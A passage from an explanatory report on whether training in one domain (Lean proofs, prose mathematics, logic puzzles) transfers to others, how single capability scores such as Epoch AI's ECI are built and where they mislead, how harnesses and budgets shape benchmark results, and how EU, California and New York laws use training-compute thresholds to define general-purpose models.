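Chung and colleagues also tried merging the weights of the fine-tuned prover and the original Qwen3-32B in various proportions. As Qwen3's share rose, the merged model called tools more often and proved fewer theorems. No proportion kept both abilities strong. This counts against the simplest version of the third view, in which developers merge a prover's weights directly into a general model. The team used distillation only to teach the prover to search, with examples that combined Qwen3's searches and Goedel-Prover's proofs, and did not try distilling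 the prover into a general model.

None of these tests measured mathematics written in prose. In *MathAdv*, two earlier versions of Goedel-Prover did badly on multiple-choice questions about which theorem or idea to use. Training in Lean may have damaged their ability to discuss mathematics, but measuring any loss would require testing the models they started from on the same questions. The scores could also be low partly because the models failed to answer in the expected format. Overall, there is good evidence that heavy training in Lean can suppress other abilities, and very little that it improves them.

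### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan and colleagues tested transfer from prose mathematics, for which far more data exists. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, on about 47,000 maths problems. They fine-tuned one copy on worked solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with the right final answer. They trained the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer.

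| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned on solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (health-care exams) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
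| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

The two copies ended up with similar maths scores. However, the copy trained with reinforcement learning improved on every test in the table, while the copy fine-tuned on solutions got worse at programming and at all four tests that need little reasoning.

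For those last four tests, the transfer index is 29 for reinforcement learning and −41 for fine-tuning. The 29 comes from an average relative gain of 52%, compared with 176% in mathematics. But CoQA, where the score started at only 10%, accounts for almost nine-tenths of that gain. Without CoQA, the index drops to about 5, so reinforcement learning more likely preserved these general abilities than greatly improved them.

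The index is even less helpful for the other reasoning tests (science, programming, planning and health care). Huan and colleagues report 80 for reinforcement learning and 69 for fine-tuning, but their published scores give about 84 and 86, which puts fine-tuning slightly ahead. ACPBench dominates both figures because the base model scored so badly on it. Another copy of the model, trained on short solutions, improved only a little in mathematics but also jumped to 69% on ACPBench, so the base model had probably failed to answer in the expected form. Without ACPBench, the index is about 15 for reinforcement learning and roughly zero for fine-tuning.

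The index can be misleading when the gain in mathematics is small. On the tests that need little reasoning, that copy's index was −250, much worse than −41, yet its average score was higher (29% against 21%).

#### What the fine-tuned model lost

HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so random answers would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the fine-tuned model mostly failed to give a usable answer. Its knowledge may have been largely intact, as Goedel-Prover's ability to use tools apparently was. A short round of retraining on the answer format, like the one Chung and colleagues used, would help show how much the model had forgotten.

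Huan and colleagues compared the trained models' word choices with those the base model would have made. One prompt asked for a resignation email. The model trained by reinforcement learning differed noticeably from the base model at 14 tokens, and the fine-tuned model at 158. The fine-tuned model's changes included many uses of "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which are useful when checking a proof but out of place in this task.

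The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself preserves abilities. The fine-tuned copy trained on another model's text, while the reinforcement-learning copy trained on its own. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was also 50 times higher for fine-tuning. On-policy distillation would help separate these causes, because the student writes its own text but learns from a teacher's probabilities instead of a reward for correct answers.

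#### Results from other models

Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models. In their main comparisons, all nine fine-tuned models had a negative index on tests that need little reasoning, and five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, scored −6.8.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from versions that could already follow instructions well, so they had more to lose than the other six models, which all started from base models. A fairer comparison used one base model and 232,000 examples covering mathematics and other subjects, such as chemistry and business. The index was 39 for reinforcement learning and −57 for fine-tuning, which supports the original finding.

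### Reinforcement learning on several subjects

In 2026, several groups tested transfer between more pairs of subjects. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. One domain was logic, with problems about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of training added to the score on each test.

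| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights-and-knaves logic puzzles improved the model's performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model had already seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that almost any reinforcement learning brought this ability out. Logic puzzles were probably much rarer in pretraining, so the model had to practise them directly.

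*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the answers, improved maths and code nearly as much as training on maths problems did. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, as training with an automatic check for correct answers soon stopped improving open-ended writing, whatever prompts the model trained on.

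Another problem with measuring transfer is that the transfer index can be high even when a model does worse than guessing. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would give 25%. Training on mathematics raised the model's score from 10.7% to 19.6%, which is still below that level. Yet the transfer index would be 133, because the science score grew by 84% and the maths score by 63%. The model had probably learned more about how to present an answer than about science.

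Bubeck's argument implies that mathematics should be an especially good source of transfer, but in these experiments it was the worst source of transfer to science. This is weak evidence against him because the model was small and the training problems were much shorter than the proofs he had in mind.

#### The order of training

Yang and colleagues then trained the model on maths and science in turn. It scored 82.8% in maths after training on maths alone, and 38.3% in science after training on science alone.

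- With maths first and science second, it scored 83.3% in maths and 40.8% in science.
- With science first and maths second, it scored 77.8% in maths and 25.4% in science.

In the second case, the science score fell because the model forgot some of what it had learned. Forgetting can't explain the lower maths score, because the model trained on maths last, so the earlier science training must have made it worse at learning maths. But some of these differences may be noise, because copies of the same model scored from 36% to 42% on the maths test at the start of training. A gap of two or three points is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

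Mixing maths, science and logic in the same batches gave scores of 80.4%, 40.0% and 95.4% respectively. Compared with training on each subject alone, this raised the logic score by seven points and science by about two, but lowered maths by two. The result gives some support to the first view, since one model beat the specialists in logic and science and nearly matched the one in maths.

*GIFT* (2026) describes training models on mathematics and on games. Training on mathematics improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores on reasoning tests the most, while training on games improved a 7-billion-parameter model more overall. Simply mixing the two did not reliably combine their benefits.

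#### Predicting which subjects will help

Transfer between two subjects depends partly on whether they push the same weights in the same direction. Let g_A be the gradient for subject A, which is the direction in weight space that increases the model's error on A fastest. Training on A moves the weights a small distance, η, against that direction. The error on B then changes by approximately

−η (g_A · g_B)

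where the dot is the sum of the products of matching entries. Take a model with two weights, where g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (1, −2). The product is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1, so the error on B falls and transfer is positive. If g_B were (−1, 2), the product would be −1, and training on A would make the model worse at B.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) describes a training schedule that compares gradients across subjects. At each stage, the schedule favours subjects in which the model is still learning and whose gradients suggest that training on them will help with the others. The paper reports that transfer varies sharply with the subject trained on, so a schedule that ignores transfer can spend too long on a subject that doesn't help with the others. The gradient comparison holds only for small training steps, so it can't predict the result of a long training run.

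### Google's promise to bring its specialists into Gemini

In 2024 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, promised to bring AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 into Gemini. Google could do this by training Gemini on the two systems' proofs, letting Gemini call the systems as tools, or combining their weights with Gemini's.

A Google DeepMind executive has said that AlphaProof generated data for Deep Think, and this is the main public evidence that Google used the specialists' output as training data. The only evidence that it did so with AlphaGeometry 2 is a suggestion by Epoch AI. Google DeepMind (2025) emphasised that Gemini worked entirely in ordinary language at the 2025 olympiad, so it no longer needed the specialists during the contest, but this doesn't show how much it had learned from them.

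The announcement mentioned theorem-proving data but did not specify how much of it was in Lean or came from AlphaProof. It also did not specify which version of Gemini was used. 9to5Google pointed out that Google had named Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model behind Deep Think in May, but in July referred only to an "advanced version" of Gemini.

Gemini can now also call AlphaProof as a tool, at least in research. AlphaProof Nexus included this option, although Gemini solved all nine of that experiment's Erdős problems in a basic loop without it. Outsiders know most about AlphaProof as a separate system because Google DeepMind published its methods in *Nature* in November 2025.

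Google has therefore partly kept the promise, but there seems to be no public evidence that it combined the specialists' weights with Gemini's. The record also doesn't show transfer, where training in one domain improves another. If AlphaProof's proofs made Gemini better at proving theorems, that was ordinary distillation. To show transfer, Google would have to train Gemini with and without those proofs and compare the two versions on other work, such as programming or biology.

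### Similar representations

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that separately trained models represent inputs in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even when one model is trained on text and another on images. Each representation is a long list of numbers, and inputs that a model treats as similar get similar lists.

Huh and colleagues tested this hypothesis by comparing nearest neighbours. If three of the ten items closest to a given picture or caption in one model are also among the ten closest in another, the overlap is 0.3. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest overlap was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear whether this counted as strong agreement. Rishi Jha and colleagues later translated representations from one text model to another without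 any matched examples (*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, 2025). This supports the hypothesis for text, though the models may be alike partly because they trained on similar data.

Even strong similarity between two models' representations would not prove that training in one domain improves performance in another. The models could group the same geometry problems together even if only one of them can solve any. Comparing two finished models can't measure how training changes a model's performance.

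### How to isolate transfer

An experiment on transfer from Lean needs a model that has never seen Lean. Researchers would therefore have to control pretraining as well as the later stages. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a suitable method, comparing a model trained on all the data with others trained without code or without mathematics. Researchers could remove Lean in the same way, then make several copies of the model and give each the same amount of reinforcement learning:

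1. One copy practises Lean proofs.
2. Another practises prose mathematics.
3. A third practises puzzles unrelated to mathematics, to measure the general effect of reinforcement learning.
4. A fourth practises a scrambled version of Lean, in which a program still checks every step but the theorems have no mathematical meaning.

Scrambling a task can show why training on other tasks helps with it. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) describes small networks that learned addition more easily when they also trained on finding the largest and the middle number in a list. When the researchers shuffled the addition task to remove the usual relationships between numbers, the extra tasks made the networks worse at it, so the benefit had come from structure that the tasks shared.

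Before the tests, every copy should get the same short training in how to present its answers and call tools, so that formatting errors aren't mistaken for lost knowledge. The tests should cover new problems in Lean, prose proofs, programming, science and following instructions. The researchers should repeat each run several times, at more than one model size, and publish the raw scores.

If the copy trained on Lean improved more at prose proofs than the copies trained on puzzles and on scrambled Lean, it would have learned some mathematics that carries over. If all three improved equally, the gain would come from reinforcement learning in general, not from Lean specifically. Adding a copy fine-tuned on finished Lean proofs would show whether the subject or the training method damaged Goedel-Prover.

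## How to measure the abilities of a unified model

A specialised system is fairly easy to score because it only needs to be tested on one kind of task. AlphaGeometry 2, for example, solved 42 of 50 olympiad geometry problems. A general model has thousands of uses, so it can do well on dozens of tests and a hospital or a chip designer still won't know how it will do on their work. One response is to combine the tests into a single score, but this works well only if a model's abilities rise and fall together.

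### One score from many benchmarks

The usual method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams and someone still has to compare them. It gives the chance of answering a question correctly as

P(correct) = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the test-taker's capability and D is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When C equals D, the test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The slope, a, sets how sharply that chance increases as C rises above D.

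Epoch AI uses this formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its overall score for language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the approach. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, D and a apply to a whole benchmark instead of one question, and the formula gives a model's expected score on that benchmark.

Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar capability, while WeirdML can distinguish models across a wider range.

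The method can also compare two models that took different tests, as long as some other models took both tests. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1. Model X took only the easy one and scored 80%, and model Y took only the hard one and scored 30%. Model Z took both, and scored 70% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. By the formula, Z's capability is 8.5 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and equal to the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 8.5 points more difficult. X's capability is 13.9 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty. Y's is 8.5 points below the hard benchmark's difficulty, and so equal to the easy one's. X is therefore about 14 points more capable than Y.

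Epoch AI does this for all its data at once, which covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to its *Included benchmarks*. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end are weak evidence of how capable a model is. The result is a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

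If the formula fits, ten points on this scale always mean the same change in the odds of success on a given benchmark, but not always the same improvement in what a model can do for people. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size in the second sense, as degrees Celsius do for heat. The ECI is therefore safer for ranking models than for deciding whether one advance was twice as big as another.

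### How much a single number explains

Researchers test whether one number is enough by looking at how strongly benchmark scores correlate across models. They often use principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, and each counts equally, the first component explains a share of the variance equal to

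(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If scores on four benchmarks are standardised and every pair has a correlation of 0.9, the first principal component explains 92.5% of the variance. It still explains 25% if the scores are completely uncorrelated, so a moderate share can be weaker evidence of a common ability than it seems.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 90% of the variance in five well-known benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied a related method to 156 models and found a share of 75%. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the share was about half.

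| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac, as Krakauer reports | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | From the 39 then in the ECI | About 50% |

The share falls as the number of benchmarks rises, but the number alone explains little of the fall. If every correlation were 0.7, going from five benchmarks to 39 would lower the share only from 76% to 71%. Larger collections probably also include less similar tests, which would explain more of it. The studies also used different methods, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

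For comparison, the first component usually explains 40–60% of the variance in people's scores on mental tests. The higher share for language models doesn't mean they are more general than people, because most studies of people compare adults at one time, whereas the models range from weak old ones to strong new ones. Similarly, top speed and radio quality would correlate strongly across cars made from 1920 to 2020, because both improved over that period. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own benchmark correlations, which have a median of 0.73 and are only slightly lower between subjects than within them.

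Krakauer partly avoids this problem by comparing models from the same period. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% for those released from September 2024 on, when developers began training models to reason at length. The drop would fit a split between reasoning and recall, but the later group had only four models. With four models, the first component must explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random. Krakauer says the data can't confirm a second factor.

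#### Claudiness

Epoch AI found a second component in its data too, though it was barely larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of long tasks with tools and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

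This finding bears on why a common factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers can afford the work. Benchmark tables would look much the same in both worlds, so a strong common factor doesn't show that gains in one ability transfer to others. If a company doubled its spending on biology data and on mathematics data every year, scores in the two subjects would correlate even if training on one did nothing for the other.

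Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models were weaker at advanced mathematics. An update, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found in May that the lead in software had persisted through most generations. The gap in mathematics may be closing, as the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their overall scores. This could happen in either world, depending on whether Anthropic had started to train harder on mathematics. Six months later a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a weakness in one generation does not reliably predict a weakness in the next.

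These comparisons use domain versions of the ECI. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics score of 160 and an overall score of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with an overall score of 160. The domain scores can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same pace.

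#### What the tests leave out

A common factor can only summarise the abilities that the tests cover. *ADELE technical blog* reports that one study of language models found three factors and another found one, and attributes the difference to the choice of models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes the strong common factor it found partly to a defect in current benchmarks, many of which measure much the same thing.

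Creativity may be partly separate from reasoning. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a common factor in 83 models' scores across six creative domains, which remained after controlling for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Two models with equal reasoning scores could therefore still differ in creative work.

Even broad indexes can differ on how two models compare. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI but scored three points lower on the index from Artificial Analysis, another testing company.

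### When the overall score is wrong about one domain

Suppose a model has an ECI of 160, and the formula predicts that it will score 70% on a test of contract law. It scores 40%. To find out how large that shortfall is in ECI points, turn the formula round:

C − D = ln(P / (1 − P)) / a.

The log-odds are 0.85 for 70% and −0.41 for 40%, a difference of 1.25. If the test's slope is 0.08, like WeirdML's, the shortfall is 1.25/0.08, or about 16 points, and in contract law this model performs like an ordinary model with an ECI of 144. If the slope is 0.21, like ARC-AGI's, the shortfall is about 6 points, and the equivalent ECI is 154. A gap of 30 percentage points can therefore be large or modest, which is a good reason to report the slope.

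The problem would hardly affect the overall score. If the legal test were one of 20 equally weighted benchmarks, a 16-point shortfall on it would lower the average by less than one point, and a law firm that looked only at the ECI would not notice it.

Noise is unlikely to explain the gap between the predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI assumes that scores vary around the prediction by 2s√(P(1 − P)), where P is the predicted score and s is the variation when P is 50%. If s is 10 percentage points, the typical variation at 70% is about 9 points, and the gap is more than three times as large. With only ten questions, though, a model that answers 70% correctly in the long run would score 40% or less about one time in 20.

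Evaluators should read the model's wrong answers before deciding that it is bad at contract law. It may have answered in the wrong format, as the fine-tuned model that scored 2.3% on yes-or-no questions probably did. It may have refused to answer, which is common in cybersecurity. Or it may have lacked a tool, such as a search engine for case law. A second legal test written by different people would also help. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks before it gives a domain score.

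The opposite error happens with specialised systems, which Epoch AI warns can get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own domain. AlphaGeometry 2, for example, could not attempt most of the tests.

### What the score belongs to

A benchmark score measures a model's weights together with the harness, tools and budget used in the test. One example is ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize launched in March 2026. It is a set of simple computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out what each game is about and then win it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, not just on the share of games won.

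In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different best scores for one model, 62.7% and 99.9%. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes that it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories instead of losing them. These are some of the results, with the cost of each full run:

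| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

At high effort, the choice of harness made a difference of 45 percentage points. Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the other harness at maximum effort. Without reasoning effort, there should have been little hidden reasoning to keep, so how the harness handled the game's history presumably mattered a lot.

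OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history got too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company benefits from higher scores, but its complaint is fair because customers use the model with the changed settings.

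ARC Prize also has a reasonable case for the Standard harness. Every company's models use the same harness, so their scores can be compared directly, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should be able to win the games with it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

People sometimes quote scores without saying which harness produced them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated widely next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and admits that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison. The two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement.

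Neither harness let Astra run code. A third harness, PRO-LONG, did, and Astra used it to write a maze solver for one game, then added code to predict how the guards would move. ARC Prize treats this as a result for the model and its tools together. Someone deciding whether to buy a product would want a score for the whole system, but a researcher asking whether one set of weights has replaced a specialist would need to know which parts of the system produced the result.

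### How long one attempt lasts

The budget is the easiest of these conditions to hide, especially in a pass@1 figure. Moalla and colleagues note that one attempt by Goedel-Architect allows up to 16 revisions of its proof plan, while one by AxProverBase allows 50 rounds of work. Both results are reported as pass@1. Counting tokens doesn't fully reveal the budget, because a token a model writes can cost 100 times as much as one it rereads from a cache.

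They instead recommend a cost–success curve, which shows how many problems the system solves within each spending limit. For each limit, they also report the average cost over all problems, including failures, with each problem's cost capped at the limit.

Suppose two systems try the same four problems, and both solve the first three but fail on the fourth. Solving the first three costs $1, $2 and $30 with System A, and $5, $6 and $7 with System B.

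| Limit per problem | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 2 solved, average $2.25 | 0 solved, average $3.00 |
| $10 | 2 solved, average $5.75 | 3 solved, average $7.00 |
| $50 | 3 solved, average $20.75 | 3 solved, average $17.00 |

Either system can look better depending on the limit, so a paper that reported a single pass@1 score for each could accurately show either one ahead, or a tie.

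The curve can also show what a given score costs. On 100 conjectures with known solutions, an agent from Google DeepMind proved 66 with a limit of $100 per problem. The simple loop h1 proved the same number with a limit of $25 using Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with less than $9 using GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness stayed the same in both h1 runs, so the drop from $25 to less than $9 shows the effect of changing the model.

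Such figures can easily leave out failures. For example, h1's cost of $121 per success on five Erdős problems counts only the spending in successful attempts. Averaged over all attempts, the cost was $138. Repeating shorter attempts up to three times cost $202 to reach at least the same success rate, though repetition did better at larger budgets.

Dollar costs are also an imperfect measure, because prices change and companies may sell computing at a loss. More effort can even cost less, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Researchers should therefore publish token counts and running times alongside dollar costs, so that others can recalculate the costs.

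### What a Lean score leaves out

Formal proof seems to avoid most of these difficulties, but Lean certifies only the formal statement, which may not be the intended one.

When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on Formal Conjectures, a public collection of research problems in Lean, it produced a short, correct disproof of a faulty version of the Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s, says roughly that any finite three-dimensional space without an edge, in which every loop can shrink to a point, is a deformed sphere. The Lean version had left out a hypothesis. Without the condition about loops, for example, the claim would be false, because a three-dimensional version of a doughnut's surface would be a counterexample.

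Mathematicians already knew that the Poincaré conjecture was true, so the mistake was obvious. A similar disproof of an open problem could pass for a discovery and add a point to the model's score. A faulty statement can also lower a score if it makes a true theorem impossible to prove. Searching for short disproofs is an easy way to find some of these errors, and the maintainers have fixed most of those that h1 exposed. The search won't find a faulty statement that is true but much easier to prove than the intended one.

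OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result raises a different problem, which is that a Lean proof may not match the written proof it is meant to formalise. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) offered both a written proof and a Lean version, and OpenAI's code repository describes the Lean files as formalisations of the paper's results. Anders Hansen's team found a mismatch between the two. Their study, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), concludes that the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Their main example is an estimate in Lemma 8.6. More generally, the Lean code often puts stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the paper does.

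For example, suppose a paper states a lemma for every function with a bounded slope, but the Lean version also requires the slope to change at a bounded rate. Lean has then checked the lemma for fewer functions. If the functions in the main argument all meet the extra condition, the final theorem can still be true and fully proved in Lean. But the paper's lemma might be false, and the Lean proof would not reveal the error.

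Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean result would still be evidence that OpenAI's system can prove the theorem, but not that it can write a correct paper about it or translate a paper faithfully.

A Lean score measures the ability to find a proof, but not the separate ability to explain it to people. Mathematicians told NPR that they believed the 166-page paper was technically correct but had learned very little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans".

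According to Zvi in *AI #196*, Anthropic has used Claude to cut its Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The shorter proof is easier to study, but length matters less than it seems to, because Lean could check the long version too. People still have to make sure that the statement and its definitions have the intended meaning. Designers of formal benchmarks should therefore state who checked the statements, and score the written proof separately from the Lean one.

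### Testing what the developer did not aim for

Developers tend to train the abilities that well-known benchmarks measure, so high scores on these benchmarks could come from general ability or from a great deal of separate training on each ability. Tests in domains that nobody had in mind when training the model are the most likely to distinguish the two.

The ECI had such a gap. Its benchmarks included almost nothing on cybersecurity, one of the fields where dangerous abilities matter most, so Epoch AI added 34 tests to produce a separate cyber score. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a cyber score but no overall score.

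Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated test of something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the common factor. It notes that outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. It also notes that a benchmark on which the best models do badly attracts more attention than one with expected results, so a list of well-known failures would exaggerate how uneven the models' abilities are.

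Researchers could reduce both problems by choosing subjects at random from a long list, including dull ones such as crop insurance or lift repair. People in each field would write new questions and keep them private. The researchers would first test some older models to estimate each test's difficulty and slope, then publish a prediction for the newest model based on its overall score. They would fix the harness, tools and budget in advance and report every result, including the unremarkable ones.

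If the predictions were usually right, they would support the deep explanation, and a single number would be more useful than its critics think. If the newest models repeatedly did worse than predicted in subjects their developers had ignored, customers would need a test for almost every use. A good score would be harder to interpret than a bad one, because the developer might have trained the model on the subject being tested, such as crop insurance.

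## What unified models mean for laws and safety rules

A law on general-purpose AI must distinguish general models from narrow ones. Developers have to know before training starts whether the law will apply to them, so legislators can't rely only on test scores. Instead, they mostly use the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs during training. The European Commission concedes in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that this is an imperfect measure of generality. However, it combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

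### The European definition

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", can do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The Act doesn't list the tasks, so the Commission added a rule of thumb. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models it had used as examples were academic projects that the law wasn't meant to cover.

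The Commission gives examples of exceptions to the rule of thumb in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech passes the test because it produces text, but it isn't general-purpose because it does only one task. A chess or weather model trained with the same amount of compute fails the test because it produces no language. The Commission counts computer code as text, so Lean proofs presumably count too.

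Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model falls into a stricter class, models "with systemic risk", if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add a model trained with less compute to the class. But the Commission can't add a narrow model, however dangerous, because the class covers only general-purpose models.

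### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. To count as a foundation model, a model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many kinds of task. The European definition depends on what a model can do, whereas California's also depends on what its developer designed it for. A huge theorem prover that happened to be good at other work might therefore count as general in Europe but not in California.

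Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework. They must also send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Internal use matters because some of the strongest mathematical results of 2026 came from models that OpenAI had not released. In Europe, internal use counts as placing a model on the market only in some cases, such as when a company needs the model to provide a service to others.

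The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same definitions and thresholds as California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

| Rule | Training compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Over 10²³ FLOP (non-binding guideline) | In force, and the Commission has been able to issue fines since 2 August 2026 |
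| EU, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | The same |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | A bill |

In Europe, developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. New York has opened registration for large developers, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

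The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, Keith (2026) reported on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding some kinds of rules for developers. One of its sponsors is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but it is unclear what they will do about AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

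### Three mathematics systems under the EU test

For many language models, the Commission estimates training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

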